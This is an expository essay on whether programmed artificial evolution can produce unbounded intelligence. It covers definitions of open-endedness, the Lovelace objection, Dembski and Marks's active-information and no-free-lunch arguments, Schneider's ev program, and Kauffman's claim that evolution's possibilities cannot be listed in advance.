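# Can programmed evolution produce unbounded intelligence?

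## How artificial evolution works and what "unbounded" could mean

Artificial evolution is a way of searching for designs with a computer. A program holds a set of candidates, copies them, makes small random changes to the copies, keeps some of the results and repeats the process. The candidates may be strings of digits, shapes, controllers for robots or whole computer programs. *Open-Ended Evolution*, a report by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues on a 2015 workshop in York, dates the first experiments to the 1950s.

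Engineers call such programs evolutionary algorithms and use them mostly to improve a design of a known type, such as a fan blade or an airfoil. Evolution on Earth has kept producing new organisms for some four billion years without settling into a final state. Researchers in artificial life, a field that tries to build lifelike processes out of software, hardware or chemicals, call this property open-endedness and would like to reproduce it. Stanley, Lehman and Soros, who work on the problem, wrote in O'Reilly's *Open-endedness* in 2017 that it had so far "proven impossible to program".

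Evolution on Earth produced human intelligence, so a computer version might produce intelligence too, perhaps without limit. Critics answer that the programmer's rules limit it from the start. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by a limit and on which rules the programmer writes.

### One generation by hand

A standard test problem in the field is to produce a string of all ones. *Optimal Mutation Rates for the (1+λ) EA on OneMax* (2020) defines the score for this problem, OneMax, as the number of ones in the string. Such a score is a fitness function, a rule written by the designer that determines which candidates stay.

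Take four strings of ten bits. The program copies each string once and flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/10, so that a copy carries one change on average and about 35% of copies carry none. One possible outcome looks like this:

| Parent | Ones | Copy | Change | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0110100101 | 5 | 0111100101 | fourth bit, 0 to 1 | 6 |
| 0010000100 | 2 | 0010000100 | none | 2 |
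| 1011010110 | 6 | 1111010110 | second bit, 0 to 1 | 7 |
| 0100100010 | 3 | 0100000010 | fifth bit, 1 to 0 | 2 |

The program now keeps the best four of the eight strings, which score 7, 6, 6 and 5. The average has risen from 4 to 6 in one generation, and two of the four original lines have died out. All of the improvement came from discarding the four lowest-scoring strings, since the changes were random and one of them did harm.

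*Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) calculates how fast this goes in the smallest version, which has one parent and makes one copy per round. The copy replaces the parent if it scores no worse. If s of the string's n bits are still zeros, the chance that a copy corrects exactly one of them and changes nothing else is at least s/(en), where e is about 2.718. The average wait for the next improvement is therefore at most en/s rounds, and adding up these waits from s = n down to s = 1 gives a total that grows like n log n. For ten bits, the total is at most about 80 copies, compared with an average of 1,024 random guesses. For a hundred bits, it is at most about 1,400 copies, compared with roughly 10^30 guesses.

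In OneMax, improvement stops once every string consists of ten ones, because no change can make any of them better. In *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, Taylor (2018) makes the general point that if individuals do not interact, and the rules for scoring and copying them never change, the population climbs to a local optimum (a candidate that no available change improves) and stays there. If all artificial evolution worked like OneMax, critics would be right that it cannot produce unbounded intelligence.

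### What the designer fixes

In OneMax the program scores the string itself. Most systems have a step in between. The genotype is the stored description that the program copies and varies, and the phenotype is the structure or behaviour that the description produces, such as a robot's gait. Taylor therefore counts three processes in any evolutionary system: generating the phenotype from the genotype, evaluating it, and reproducing with variation. He writes the generation step as

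p = M_L(g, c_a, c_b),

where g is the genotype, p the phenotype and M the mapping from one to the other. L stands for the fixed laws of the system, c_a for the physical surroundings and c_b for the other organisms nearby. L appears in his formulas for evaluation and reproduction as well. Evaluation also depends on both kinds of surroundings, which can change during a run even though L cannot.

A designer normally settles five things before the run starts. The encoding sets the form of a genotype, which is always ten bits in the example. The variation operators determine which changes can happen, here single bit flips but no insertions. The selection rule determines which individuals stay. The environment is whatever the phenotype has to cope with, which is nothing in OneMax but may be a simulated landscape with gravity and friction in other systems. The fifth is the machine that runs the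 process, with its instruction set and memory. In this report, "programmed" means set before the run and not changeable by anything that happens in it.

Selection can also happen without a written score, which is called intrinsic selection. In Tierra and Avida, two artificial worlds of self-copying computer programs, a program persists if it gets itself copied and disappears if it doesn't. Taylor thinks the difference matters a great deal, because a process that the organisms carry out themselves can evolve along with them, unlike a hard-coded one. Hard-coding a way to change the process helps little, since the process can then change only in the ways the designer's mechanism provides. By his account, every artificial system up to that time had some or most of the three processes hard-coded.

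Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, call such hard-coded parts shortcuts, and the fitness function is a classic example. Banzhaf and colleagues disagree with the many researchers who believe that a written score rules out open-endedness. If the score measures, for example, how much food an organism takes in, and all the organisms eat from the same supply, then an organism's score depends on its neighbours. What it takes to score well can therefore change even though the scoring rule stays the same.

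### The argument for a bound

The critics' claim can now take the form of an argument:

1. The parts of artificial evolution are programmed.
2. Whatever is programmed is bounded.
3. So any intelligence that artificial evolution produces is bounded.

Two approaches could weaken the first premise. Some programs rewrite their own code as they run, although *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) notes that most programming languages are designed to prevent this. Taylor suggests connecting an evolving system to the internet, so that part of its environment would come from outside the program. But the machine's instruction set stays fixed in both cases, so the critics seem right that something important is always programmed.

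The second premise is the problem, because "bounded" has at least four meanings. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) collects definitions of open-ended evolution from three decades of work, and they differ in much the same way. One requires only that the possible types far outnumber the individuals alive at any time, another requires that complexity can increase indefinitely, and a third requires "significantly new kinds" of adaptation. A system can easily meet one of these definitions but not another.

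#### A finite number of forms

Ten bits can form only 1,024 different strings. Any real computer has finite memory, so it too can form only a finite number of strings, and in this sense the premise is true.

The limit set by finite memory also matters little in practice. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) puts the number of programs that fit into one terabyte at about 7 × 10^2408239965311, and treats the space as infinite for practical purposes. Banzhaf and colleagues distinguish systems that are open-ended in theory from those that are open-ended in effect, which still have room for new things at the point they have reached. They conjecture that no finite system of discrete parts can be open-ended in theory, and they raise the same doubt about any physical system in a finite universe. That doubt extends to biological evolution, which *Characterizing Open-Ended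 Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) calls "effectively open-ended" because the space of possible organisms is so large. Computers are at a real disadvantage because they have far fewer memory cells than the world has molecules, but the difference is one of degree.

#### A ceiling on complexity

A process might produce an enormous number of forms without any of them exceeding a certain level of complexity. Similarly, *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) claims that simulated evolution has not produced anything as complex as living things, and that running an evolutionary algorithm for longer yields diminishing returns. This track record would show that programming itself imposes the ceiling only if nothing else could explain it, but a static fitness function or a very simple environment could explain much of it.

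Banzhaf and colleagues derive one kind of limit from finite resources. Suppose that m parts combine into a larger whole, m of these wholes combine into a still larger one, and so on. An entity at level k then uses m^k basic parts. With m = 10 and a trillion basic parts, the machine has room for only one entity at level 12. Selection also weakens at higher levels because the populations are smaller. At the York workshop, David Ackley described the extreme case, a population of one that lives forever.

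This is a better argument than simply counting possible strings. But it also applies to the biosphere, and Banzhaf and colleagues leave open whether life on Earth still has room for new levels. Its implications for intelligence are also unclear, because their scheme can place multicellular organisms, including humans, only two levels above bacteria.

#### No new kinds of thing

Perhaps the critics mean that a program can only rearrange what it began with. Two closely related classifications of novelty are relevant here. Banzhaf and colleagues distinguish an observer's model of a system, which lists the things in it and how they can vary, from the meta-model, the set of concepts the observer uses to write such models. They call novelty "variation" if the model already covers it, "innovation" if it requires a change to the model, and "emergence" if it requires a change to the concepts. A later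 paper renamed emergence "transformation". Taylor builds on this and names three kinds of open-endedness: exploratory, where new points in a known space are steadily produced; expansive, where the space grows; and transformational, where new kinds of space open up. Taylor's examples all come from simulated creatures with evolved bodies.

| Level of novelty | Example | Kind of open-endedness | Example |
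|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | flipping a bit in a string of fixed length | Exploratory | limbs of a length not seen before |
| Innovation | duplicating a gene | Expansive | walking on legs, where creatures had only moved like snakes |
| Emergence | single cells forming a multicellular organism | Transformational | flight, where creatures had only moved on the ground |

The two schemes do not match exactly. Banzhaf and colleagues do not count variation alone as open-ended, since a moving car also varies. Taylor does, because a fixed space of possibilities may be too large to exhaust within the lifetime of the universe. Banzhaf and colleagues also count only the first appearance of a new level as emergence, because the observer's concepts include that level afterwards. Taylor measures every change against the concepts the observer had at the outset, so a second transition of the same sort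 still counts as transformational.

In both schemes, novelty is relative to a description, so whether the critics' premise is true depends largely on the description chosen. Every state of a computer is a pattern of bits, so someone who describes the run in bits will never need a new concept, whatever evolves. The same is true of someone who describes an eagle in particles. Taylor accepts this, saying that the extra room for life was always there in physics and chemistry and that a transformational novelty reveals a gap in the observer's model. So if the description in bits counts against computers, the description in particles also counts against nature. The remaining objection is that nature's laws are rich, while most artificial evolution, Taylor observes, takes place in very impoverished worlds.

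The same relativity makes new kinds hard to detect. *TerraLingua* (2026) points out that most definitions require researchers to name the entities and dimensions of interest beforehand, while an open-ended system produces novelty along dimensions that no one can fully anticipate. A counter built before the run may therefore miss new kinds that emerge during it.

#### Nothing the designer did not specify

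A program and its inputs, including its source of random numbers, together determine every output. If determining an output counts as specifying it, then the designer has specified everything, and the premise is true of every program, even one whose results surprise the people who wrote it.

Specifying something usually means having it in mind, though. In OneMax the designer knows the answer before the run. If the score is instead the number of lists that a candidate program sorts correctly, the designer has supplied a test but may not have a program that passes it. In harder cases no one could work out the result from the code in advance. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* argues that where earlier steps change the rules for later ones, there is no general way to find the state at step n without running the steps. Banzhaf and colleagues distinguish the engineering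 model of a piece of software, which describes what the programmer is building, from the scientific model, which an observer draws up by watching it run. Open-endedness can appear in the scientific model without being in the engineering model, and it should be absent from the engineering model if the experiment is to show that simple rules can produce it.

An argument like the critics' works only if "bounded" means the same thing in the premise and the conclusion. The premise is easiest to defend if "bounded" means that the program can produce only a finite number of forms, or that its code determines its outputs. Either kind of bound is compatible with an intelligence far beyond any human's. A low ceiling on complexity or a lack of new kinds of ability would limit intelligence, but neither follows just because somebody wrote the program.

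### Endless novelty and growing intelligence

In this report, "intelligence" means competence over a wide range of tasks. A system becomes more intelligent by handling more kinds of task or by handling the same ones better. Open-endedness is a different property, and a system can easily have one without the other.

Alastair Channon gives the shortest proof in the York report. If strings can vary in length and selection favours longer ones, new adaptive traits will keep appearing until memory runs out, even though no string will ever be able to do anything.

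Arend Hintze built a less obvious case, which Taylor examines in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*. Each agent starts at the centre of a grid and follows its genome, a sequence of the symbols right, left and forward. It earns points for every square it crosses, but fewer points the more agents have crossed that square, so there is always a reason to go where others do not. Hintze found that the complexity of the genomes, measured by compressed file size, grew exponentially, as did the differences between separate runs. However, he considered the agents' behaviour underwhelming. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, call the diversity trivial because the agents differ from one another but are statistically much the same. Taylor attributes this to the agents' world, where each symbol has one fixed meaning and there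 are no laws of physics through which a sequence of turns could come to do anything else.

Hintze concluded that the field needs better definitions of complexity and diversity. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) attempts a definition that ties novelty directly to competence, though for learning agents rather than evolution. Its test is whether increasingly valuable performance requires an agent to keep acquiring information at a rate that does not approach zero. Neither an infinite choice of actions nor unlimited rewards is enough to pass. Channon's strings would fail because once an agent knows how to add a bit, it has nothing more to learn.

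Taylor insists that reaching a threshold of complexity and sustaining innovation are separate goals. The same surely holds for intelligence, because a process could reach human-level competence and then never improve further. Such a process would be bounded, but hardly anyone would call it a failure. Hughes and colleagues (2024) have claimed that open-endedness is essential to any artificial superhuman intelligence. Even if they are right, open-endedness is not sufficient, since Hintze's agents have the exploratory kind and can only walk around a grid.

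## The view that a program returns only what its designer put in

The claim that a designer has already specified everything a program produces is much older than artificial evolution. In 1843, Ada Lovelace published an English translation, with her own notes, of Menabrea's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, which describes a mechanical computer that Babbage designed but never completed. The engine, she wrote, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She wrote that it could help people use what they already knew but could not anticipate any truth. She did expect it to help science indirectly, because people would see formulas differently after rearranging them for the engine.

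In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered two versions of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never do anything really new and that it can never surprise us. He asked who could be certain that his own original work was not simply the growth of a seed planted by teaching. He also wrote that machines often surprised him, and he thought people denied this because they assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He had written a small program that answered one sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer a number it had not yet been given.

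Surprise is weak evidence of originality, though. By his own account, Turing was often surprised because he had calculated carelessly.

Turing's proposal for building an intelligent machine is a better answer to Lovelace. He suggested writing a simple "child machine" and teaching it, and he compared the search for a good child machine to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment replaces natural selection. He hoped this search would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that fixes it. The experimenter has to recognise a good machine, which is easier than knowing how to write one.

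Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci replaced surprise with a stricter criterion in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). A program passes their Lovelace test if it produces something through a repeatable process, rather than a hardware fluke, and its designer cannot explain how. Whether artificial evolution could pass depends on what "explain" means. A designer can log every copy, mutation and score, and in that sense can explain any result. If the designer must also explain why an evolved design works, the program could pass until somebody figures that out. The test would then measure what people understand at the time and wouldn't settle where the design came from.

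### Active information

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, and Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, have turned Lovelace's objection into a calculation, partly with their colleague Winston Ewert. They write as advocates of intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer. *Conservation of Information in Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2009) never mentions this view, although one of its supposedly random strings spells "listen are these designed too" backwards. Dembski presented the paper as support for intelligent design in *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature* (2009). Their argument is still important to the movement, and the notes to Intelligent Design the Future's *Bill Dembski Reveals the Hidden Cost of Information* (2026) describe it as one of the theory's mathematical pillars. None of this makes the argument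 wrong, and anyone can check its steps.

The calculation compares two probabilities. Let p be the probability that a blind search finds the target, and q the probability that the actual search finds it. For a single blind guess, p is the number of acceptable answers divided by the number of candidates. Dembski and Marks convert both probabilities into bits:

| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
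| Endogenous information | −log2 p | how hard the problem is for blind search |
| Exogenous information | −log2 q | how hard it still is for the actual search |
| Active information | log2(q/p) | how much better the actual search does |

Their example is a combination lock with five wheels, each numbered from zero to nine. Eight different guesses open it with probability 8/100,000, or 13.6 bits. A hint that all five digits are even leaves only 3,125 combinations, so eight guesses succeed with probability 8/3,125, or 8.6 bits. The hint therefore provides 5 bits of active information. A false hint makes active information negative, because the search then does worse than blind guessing.

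They apply the same measure to Richard Dawkins's "weasel" program, from *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). The program works much like the OneMax example, but it uses letters instead of bits, and in each round it keeps the copy that most resembles the phrase METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. Each of the phrase's 28 characters could be any of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27^28 (about 10^40) possible strings, which gives about 133 bits of endogenous information. The biologist Joe Felsenstein, in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else*, reports that one version of the program needs only about 728 tries. If we treat this as a success rate of 1/728 per try, the exogenous information is about 9.5 bits and the active information about 124 bits.

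Dembski and Marks themselves analyse a version that freezes each letter as soon as it is correct. With an alphabet of N symbols and a phrase of L characters, the probability of having the whole phrase after Q guesses is

q = (1 − (1 − 1/N)^Q)^L.

The search needs 99 guesses for a better than even chance of finding the weasel phrase. It is this fast because each guess shows which letters are right, whereas a wrong guess in a blind search shows only that the phrase as a whole is wrong.

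Dembski and Marks conclude that it is inappropriate to describe evolutionary algorithms as creating new information. They think the programmer supplies the information by building knowledge of the problem into the search. They are right about Dawkins's weasel program, because the programmer typed in the target phrase. Storing a phrase of that length takes 133 bits, which is exactly the endogenous information of the problem. Dawkins conceded in The Blind Watchmaker that the program is misleading in this respect because life has no distant target. He only meant it to show how much better cumulative selection works than a single random draw.

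But active information compares two success rates without identifying what caused the difference. Dembski and Marks calculate that a blind search gains about log2 Q bits by making Q guesses instead of one. A search that makes 1,024 guesses therefore has about 10 bits of active information, even though its designer supplied no information about the target. Dembski and Marks need a separate argument to show that any active information beyond this came from the designer.

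### The cost of finding a good search

They call this argument conservation of information. Dembski's *Conservation of Information Made Simple* (Evolution News and Views, 2012) illustrates it with a die. Suppose you want item 6 out of six items. Rolling the die gives you a 1/6 chance. You then find a machine that delivers item 6 half the time and each of the other items a tenth of the time. However, there could just as well be a machine that favours item 1, or item 2, and so on. If you can't tell the six machines apart, your chance of picking the right one and then getting item 6 from it is 1/6 × 1/2, or 1/12. Dembski concludes that the machine has made things worse.

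The figure of 1/12 leaves out the five wrong machines, each of which still delivers item 6 a tenth of the time. They add another 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/12. The total is 1/6, the same as with the die, so picking a machine at random neither helps nor hurts.

In general, if a search raises the chance of success from p to q, the chance of finding such a search blindly is at most p/q. Each additional bit of active information halves this upper limit. *The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010) develops this result into a theory of searching for searches. Dembski compares a good search to an accurate treasure map. There is a map for every spot on the island, and most mark the wrong spot, so finding the right map is as hard as finding the treasure.

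The theorem holds for someone who picks a search without knowing anything about the problem. Engineers don't do this, and Dembski would agree, since he argues that intelligence has to pick the search. The treasure map comparison is misleading, however, because a map contains the answer. The important question for artificial evolution is whether someone can pick a good search without having the answer.

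### No free lunch

Dembski and Marks also rely on a theorem that has nothing to do with intelligent design. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered a finite set of candidates X and a finite set of possible scores Y. A problem is a function f that gives every candidate a score, and there are |Y|^|X| such functions. An algorithm picks the next candidate on the basis of the scores it has seen so far, and it never tests the same candidate twice. Let d be the sequence of scores that an algorithm has seen after m tests. For any two algorithms a1 and a2, and any sequence d, the theorem states that

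Σ_f P(d | f, m, a1) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a2),

where the sum runs over all possible functions. Averaged over every function with equal weight, all algorithms therefore do equally well by any measure that depends only on the scores they have seen. This includes random search, and also an algorithm that always moves towards worse candidates.

For example, suppose three candidates, A, B and C, each score 0 or 1, which makes eight possible problems. One algorithm tests A and then B. Another tests A, then tests B if A scored 1 and C if A scored 0. After two tests, each algorithm has found a 1 in six of the eight problems. The second algorithm gains nothing by using A's score, because that score gives no information about B or C when all eight problems count equally.

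There are 11^1024 possible functions that give each ten-bit string a whole-number score from 0 to 10, and OneMax, which counts the ones in the string, is one of them. In almost all the others, flipping one bit affects the score as unpredictably as replacing the whole string.

Wolpert and Macready wrote that the problems practitioners face certainly don't follow a uniform distribution. But they added that the existence of structure in a problem is not enough reason to prefer a particular algorithm. There is no formal assurance that an algorithm will work unless someone knows what the structure is and chooses the algorithm to fit it.

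This supports Dembski on an important point. An evolutionary algorithm needs a suitable fitness landscape, which is the pattern of scores across neighbouring candidates. Dembski observes that some simulations with selection, copying and mutation solve hard problems while others go nowhere, so these three ingredients can't account for the difference. He also tells of an engineer at Boeing who called himself a "penalty-function artist" because his success depended on finding a scoring rule that suited the problem. It is harder to say how much someone must know to provide a suitable landscape.

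### Where good landscapes come from

In *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2007), the mathematician Olle Häggström objected to the uniform average. Giving all functions equal weight amounts to a strong assumption about nature, though it may look like a neutral way to express ignorance. The assumption implies that changing one letter of a genome is as disastrous as replacing the entire genome with random letters. Biologists know that this is false, since many mutations have little effect.

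Felsenstein and English, in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, make a related case against a later paper by Dembski, Ewert and Marks. In their example, an organism starts with a random sequence of 1,000 DNA bases and moves to the fittest of the 3,000 sequences that differ from it by one base, if that is an improvement. The target is the single fittest sequence. After one move, the organism is about 3,001 times as likely to have reached the target as a random draw, which is 11.6 bits of active information. English also simulated the process on a landscape of pure noise, where neighbouring sequences have unrelated fitnesses. The organism typically ended on a peak higher than 99.98% of all sequences. Felsenstein and English conclude that differences in fitness between genotypes are enough to produce active information, without a designer choosing the landscape.

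The noise example proves less than they suggest. The organism looks at 3,001 sequences to make its first move, and 3,001 blind guesses would be about 3,001 times as likely to hit the target as one guess. The best of about 5,000 random sequences would, on average, beat 99.98% of all possible sequences. The organism does well on pure noise because it makes many comparisons, and the no-free-lunch theorem still holds.

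Smooth landscapes are different because they have no local peaks to get stuck on. Felsenstein and English calculate that 49 moves on such a landscape lead to the target from about 1.2 × 10^107 different starting points, an advantage of roughly 356 bits. Those moves require about 147,000 comparisons, and 147,000 blind guesses would provide only 17 bits. Nearly all of the advantage comes from neighbours having similar fitness.

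Felsenstein and English attribute this similarity to ordinary physics, in which most things interact only weakly with most other things. Felsenstein gives the example of moving a pebble in his back yard, which disturbs a few blades of grass but doesn't rearrange the trees and fences. If small changes did have such large effects, natural selection could not work. He accepts that, on this view, natural selection transfers information from the fitness landscape into the genotype. Dembski can still ask who arranged the laws of physics, but that is a question about the origin of the universe.

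The objection is more serious for artificial evolution than for biology because a programmer writes the laws of the simulated world. But a programmer can supply a smooth fitness landscape without knowing what evolution will find there. For example, someone who simulates gravity and friction to evolve walking robots ensures that small changes to a leg usually have small effects, without specifying a way to walk. Dembski and Marks themselves acknowledge that evolutionary algorithms do well on a wide range of problems. Such success would be hard to explain if every problem required its own information about where to find a solution.

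### The dispute over ev

The two sides have also argued about ev, a program by the molecular biologist Thomas Schneider. Proteins that control genes must find specific places on the DNA, called binding sites. Ev simulates genomes with 16 such sites and a recogniser that has to find them. In a genome of G positions with γ sites, it takes log2(G/γ) bits to locate a site. With 256 positions and 16 sites, this is 4 bits per site.

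The sites begin as random sequences, with essentially no information that a recogniser could use. Ev selects organisms that find their binding sites and do not mistake other places for sites. Over the generations, the information in the sites grows to about 4 bits each, just enough to locate them. After 1,000 generations, Schneider copied the population and switched off selection in one copy. The pattern in the sites decayed there but persisted where selection continued. He found a similar match between the information needed and the information present in the bacterium *E. coli*, where locating one of about 4,000 genes takes a little over 10 bits and the actual sites contain about 10.35.

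Montañez, Ewert, Dembski and Marks examined ev in 2010. According to Evolution News and Views' *The Evolutionary Informatics Lab* (2012), they attributed its success mainly to the structure of the recogniser and to a score that counts the remaining errors, and gave the evolutionary algorithm no credit. They made similar objections to Avida. Schneider replied that they had looked only at the information needed to locate the sites, which depends on genome size and the number of sites, and had ignored the information in the sites themselves, which starts at zero and evolves.

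In a 2011 reply, Marks agreed that the genome gains information by extracting it from the environment. This leaves little disagreement about what happens in ev, where the genomes acquire information through selection under conditions the programmer set. Schneider regards this as a model of what happens in nature, while his critics credit the programmer. Ev is also less rigged than the weasel, because Schneider specified the positions of the sites but not the sequences that would mark them or the recogniser that would read them.

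### A test without an answer

Dembski and Marks give an example that undermines the comparison with a treasure map. A burglar can improve the odds of opening a locked safe by knowing something about the combination, such as that all its numbers are odd, or by knowing how the lock works and listening to the tumblers. Both kinds of knowledge count as active information. But listening to the tumblers works on any safe of that type, and a burglar who does so learns the combination only by opening the safe.

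The weasel program contains its target phrase from the start. Engineering applications generally start with a way to evaluate designs instead of the answer. Dembski and Marks's *Evolutionary Informatics* shows an antenna that NASA designed by evolutionary search, and lists the engineers' contributions to such a search as a model with adjustable parameters and a measure of how good a design is. A program can calculate how well any given shape transmits without containing a shape that transmits well. The antenna search may have as much active information as the weasel program, so we can't tell from that amount alone whether the designer knew the answer.

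A defender could reply that the answer was implicit in the model and the measure. Dembski traces his principle to the biologist Peter Medawar, who used "conservation of information" for the idea that logical consequences contain nothing beyond the axioms they follow from. In this sense a simulation produces nothing new, but neither does a mathematician who proves a theorem. This reply brings back the assumption Turing rejected, that whoever has the premises already has the consequences.

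If a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes that nobody has written down, one line of code can still test a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them and comparing the result with the number. The number determines its prime factors, but the person who wrote the test may not know them.

The example also shows how little a test may help. If it reveals only whether a pair is exactly right, evolution has nothing to climb and does no better than guessing. A useful test has to reward partial progress, and Dembski is right that finding one can take skill and knowledge. Turing noticed a related limit. If a teacher communicates with a machine only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the machine can't exceed their total number. This limits how much a search can learn from each evaluation, but a longer run includes more evaluations. (Whether the output of a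 fixed program can keep growing in complexity is a separate question, which involves Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object.)

A weak chess player can run a tournament between programs and keep the winners, because the rules determine who has won. The programs can then become much better at chess than the person who set up the tournament. Nobody has to write down a perfect game, and improvement doesn't have to stop at a fixed score as long as the opponents keep improving. The designer's choice still limits what evolves, because the tournament favors only abilities that help win at chess.

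## The view that no program can list evolution's possibilities in advance

Dembski and Marks's calculations need a complete list of candidates, such as the 100,000 settings of a lock or the 27^28 strings in the weasel program. In *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that nobody could make such a list for life on Earth. He explains new organs by mutation and natural selection and does not support intelligent design. But he thinks evolution keeps changing what is possible in ways nobody can state beforehand, and he and his co-authors have concluded that computer programs can't do the same. If they are right, artificial evolution lacks something that helped to produce human intelligence.

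### From screwdrivers to swim bladders

Kauffman begins with how physicists make predictions. To predict how seven balls will move on a billiard table, a physicist writes down the position and momentum of each ball and the location of the table's edges, then applies Newton's laws. The balls and the table define the phase space, the set of all positions and momenta the balls could have. The physicist knows this set before predicting anything.

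The prediction may still fail. Newton's laws govern how the Sun, the Earth and Venus pull on one another, but a tiny error in the starting positions can grow exponentially, so their distant future is unpredictable. Kauffman calls a possibility "unprestatable" if nobody could have listed it before it arose. The future of these three bodies is not unprestatable, because the phase space already includes every combination of positions and momenta they could reach. His standard example of something unprestatable is the swim bladder, the organ that keeps a fish from sinking or rising. He claims that nobody could have listed it as a possibility before it evolved.

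His argument for this starts with a screwdriver. It can drive a screw, open a can of paint or wedge a door. Tied to a stick, it can spear fish, and its owner can rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. Kauffman and Roli (2023), in *A third transition in science?*, add that nobody in 1690 could have used a screwdriver to short an electric connection. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The number of uses is indefinite. It isn't eleven, say, and nobody knows whether it is infinite, because uses depend on what people want and what else they have to hand.
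2. Uses have no natural order, as whole numbers do, and one use doesn't imply another. Nobody can deduce from an engine block's use as a paperweight that its corners will crack coconuts.
3. So no procedure can list all the uses.
4. Organisms evolve by finding new uses for the parts they have.
5. So nobody can write down the space of biological possibilities beforehand.

The fourth step needs a meaning of "use" that doesn't involve a mind. Kauffman defines a part's function as whichever of its effects helps keep the whole organism in existence. The heart pumps blood and also makes sounds, but only the pumping is its function. Any of a part's other effects may become useful when circumstances change. If a protein in a bacterium happens to help in a new environment, and the bacterium's descendants inherit it, natural selection will probably spread it.

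Exaptation is the use of an existing part for a function it was not selected for. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) gives the swim bladder as its main example. On their account, water got into the lungs of some fish, which left a sac of air and water that could evolve into an organ for controlling buoyancy. The swim bladder also created a new habitat, since a worm or bacterium might evolve to live only there. In another exaptation, jaw bones of early vertebrates became the bones of the middle ear. Longo and colleagues argue that nobody could list every exaptation humans might undergo in the next three million years, because nobody can name all the future environments, tell which features will matter in them or know when the list is complete.

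They conclude that evolution can have no equations of motion, because nobody knows which variables to put into them. Kauffman's *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009) makes the same point about probabilities, since someone who doesn't know the possible outcomes can't say how likely any of them is. This would rule out applying a calculation like Dembski and Marks's to swim bladders, but not to DNA sequences of a given length, which are easy to list.

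Size alone doesn't prevent a program from listing a space of possibilities in advance. Longo and colleagues estimate that making every protein of 200 amino acids just once would take 10^39 times the lifetime of the universe. Evolution can therefore try only a minute fraction of them, and which ones it tries depends on history. But a short program could generate all 20^200 sequences if it had the time. An unknown number of variables isn't enough to prevent such a listing either. Longo and colleagues point out that physicists can deal with a gas whose number of particles varies, because they already know what properties any additional particle will have. In biology, they argue, the kinds of property that matter are unknown.

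### Listing uses and recognising them

The third step of the argument doesn't follow from the first two. A program can list things that have no natural order by giving them an arbitrary one. For example, it can generate every string of English letters and spaces, starting with the shortest and going through each length alphabetically. Every English description of a use for a screwdriver appears somewhere in the output, including the one with the electric connection.

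Such a list would have been useless in 1690, because the program can't separate the strings that describe real uses from the rest, and a reader at the time wouldn't have understood the line about electricity. The argument is more convincing as a claim that nobody can pick out in advance which possibilities will matter.

Kauffman and Roli describe their case as "not a mathematical proof but a conceptual demonstration", yet they draw a sweeping conclusion from it. They argue that since nobody can list the uses of a screwdriver or of an engine block, nobody can prove that the two sets of uses are the same or different. They infer that set theory, numbers and differential equations don't apply to new adaptations, a conclusion they had defended earlier in *The World Is Not a Theorem* (Kauffman and Roli, 2021).

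But mathematicians often reason about sets that no procedure can list, such as the set of all programs that run forever. Two sets can also be identical without anyone being able to prove it. So the difficulty of listing uses doesn't rule out a mathematical theory of new adaptations, though it may make such a theory useless for prediction.

### From organisms to machines

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) extends the argument to computers using the idea of an affordance, an opportunity or obstacle that the surroundings present to a particular agent. A horizontal surface, for instance, gives a person a place to sit. They argue that general intelligence requires improvisation, which means finding and exploiting new affordances. Nobody can list these beforehand, so they think no algorithm can handle them. If so, no computer can have true general intelligence,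 even if it controls a robot. They also consider attempts to program open-ended evolution "doomed to fail".

However, an algorithm can find new uses for things without a list of them. A program that simulates solid objects could push a stick under a door at random and record that the door stays shut, even if its code didn't mention wedges. Natural selection had no list either, yet the swim bladder evolved. Kauffman and Roli say that organisms can seize affordances without a mind, through blind variation and selection. The argument against machines must therefore rest on some other difference between organisms and programs.

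In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger (2023) describes three differences between organisms and programs. The first is that organisms make themselves. A cell's enzymes help produce its other components, including more enzymes, and the cell must keep doing this to stay alive. So the cell has a goal, staying alive, that nobody gave it, whereas a program's goals come from the people who write or train it. For Jaeger, agency means acting on one's own goals.

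The second difference is in their bodies. Engineers separate software from hardware so that the same computer can run many programs. In a cell, the two are hard to separate, because the genes code for the enzymes that read the genes. Those enzymes work only after folding into the right shape. The genes do not spell out this shape, which depends on the chemistry of the whole cell.

Third, organisms live in what Jaeger calls a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and most problems are not precisely defined. An organism first has to work out what is relevant to it. Programs operate in a small world, where somebody has chosen the data's format and every problem is already well defined, though it may be too hard to solve.

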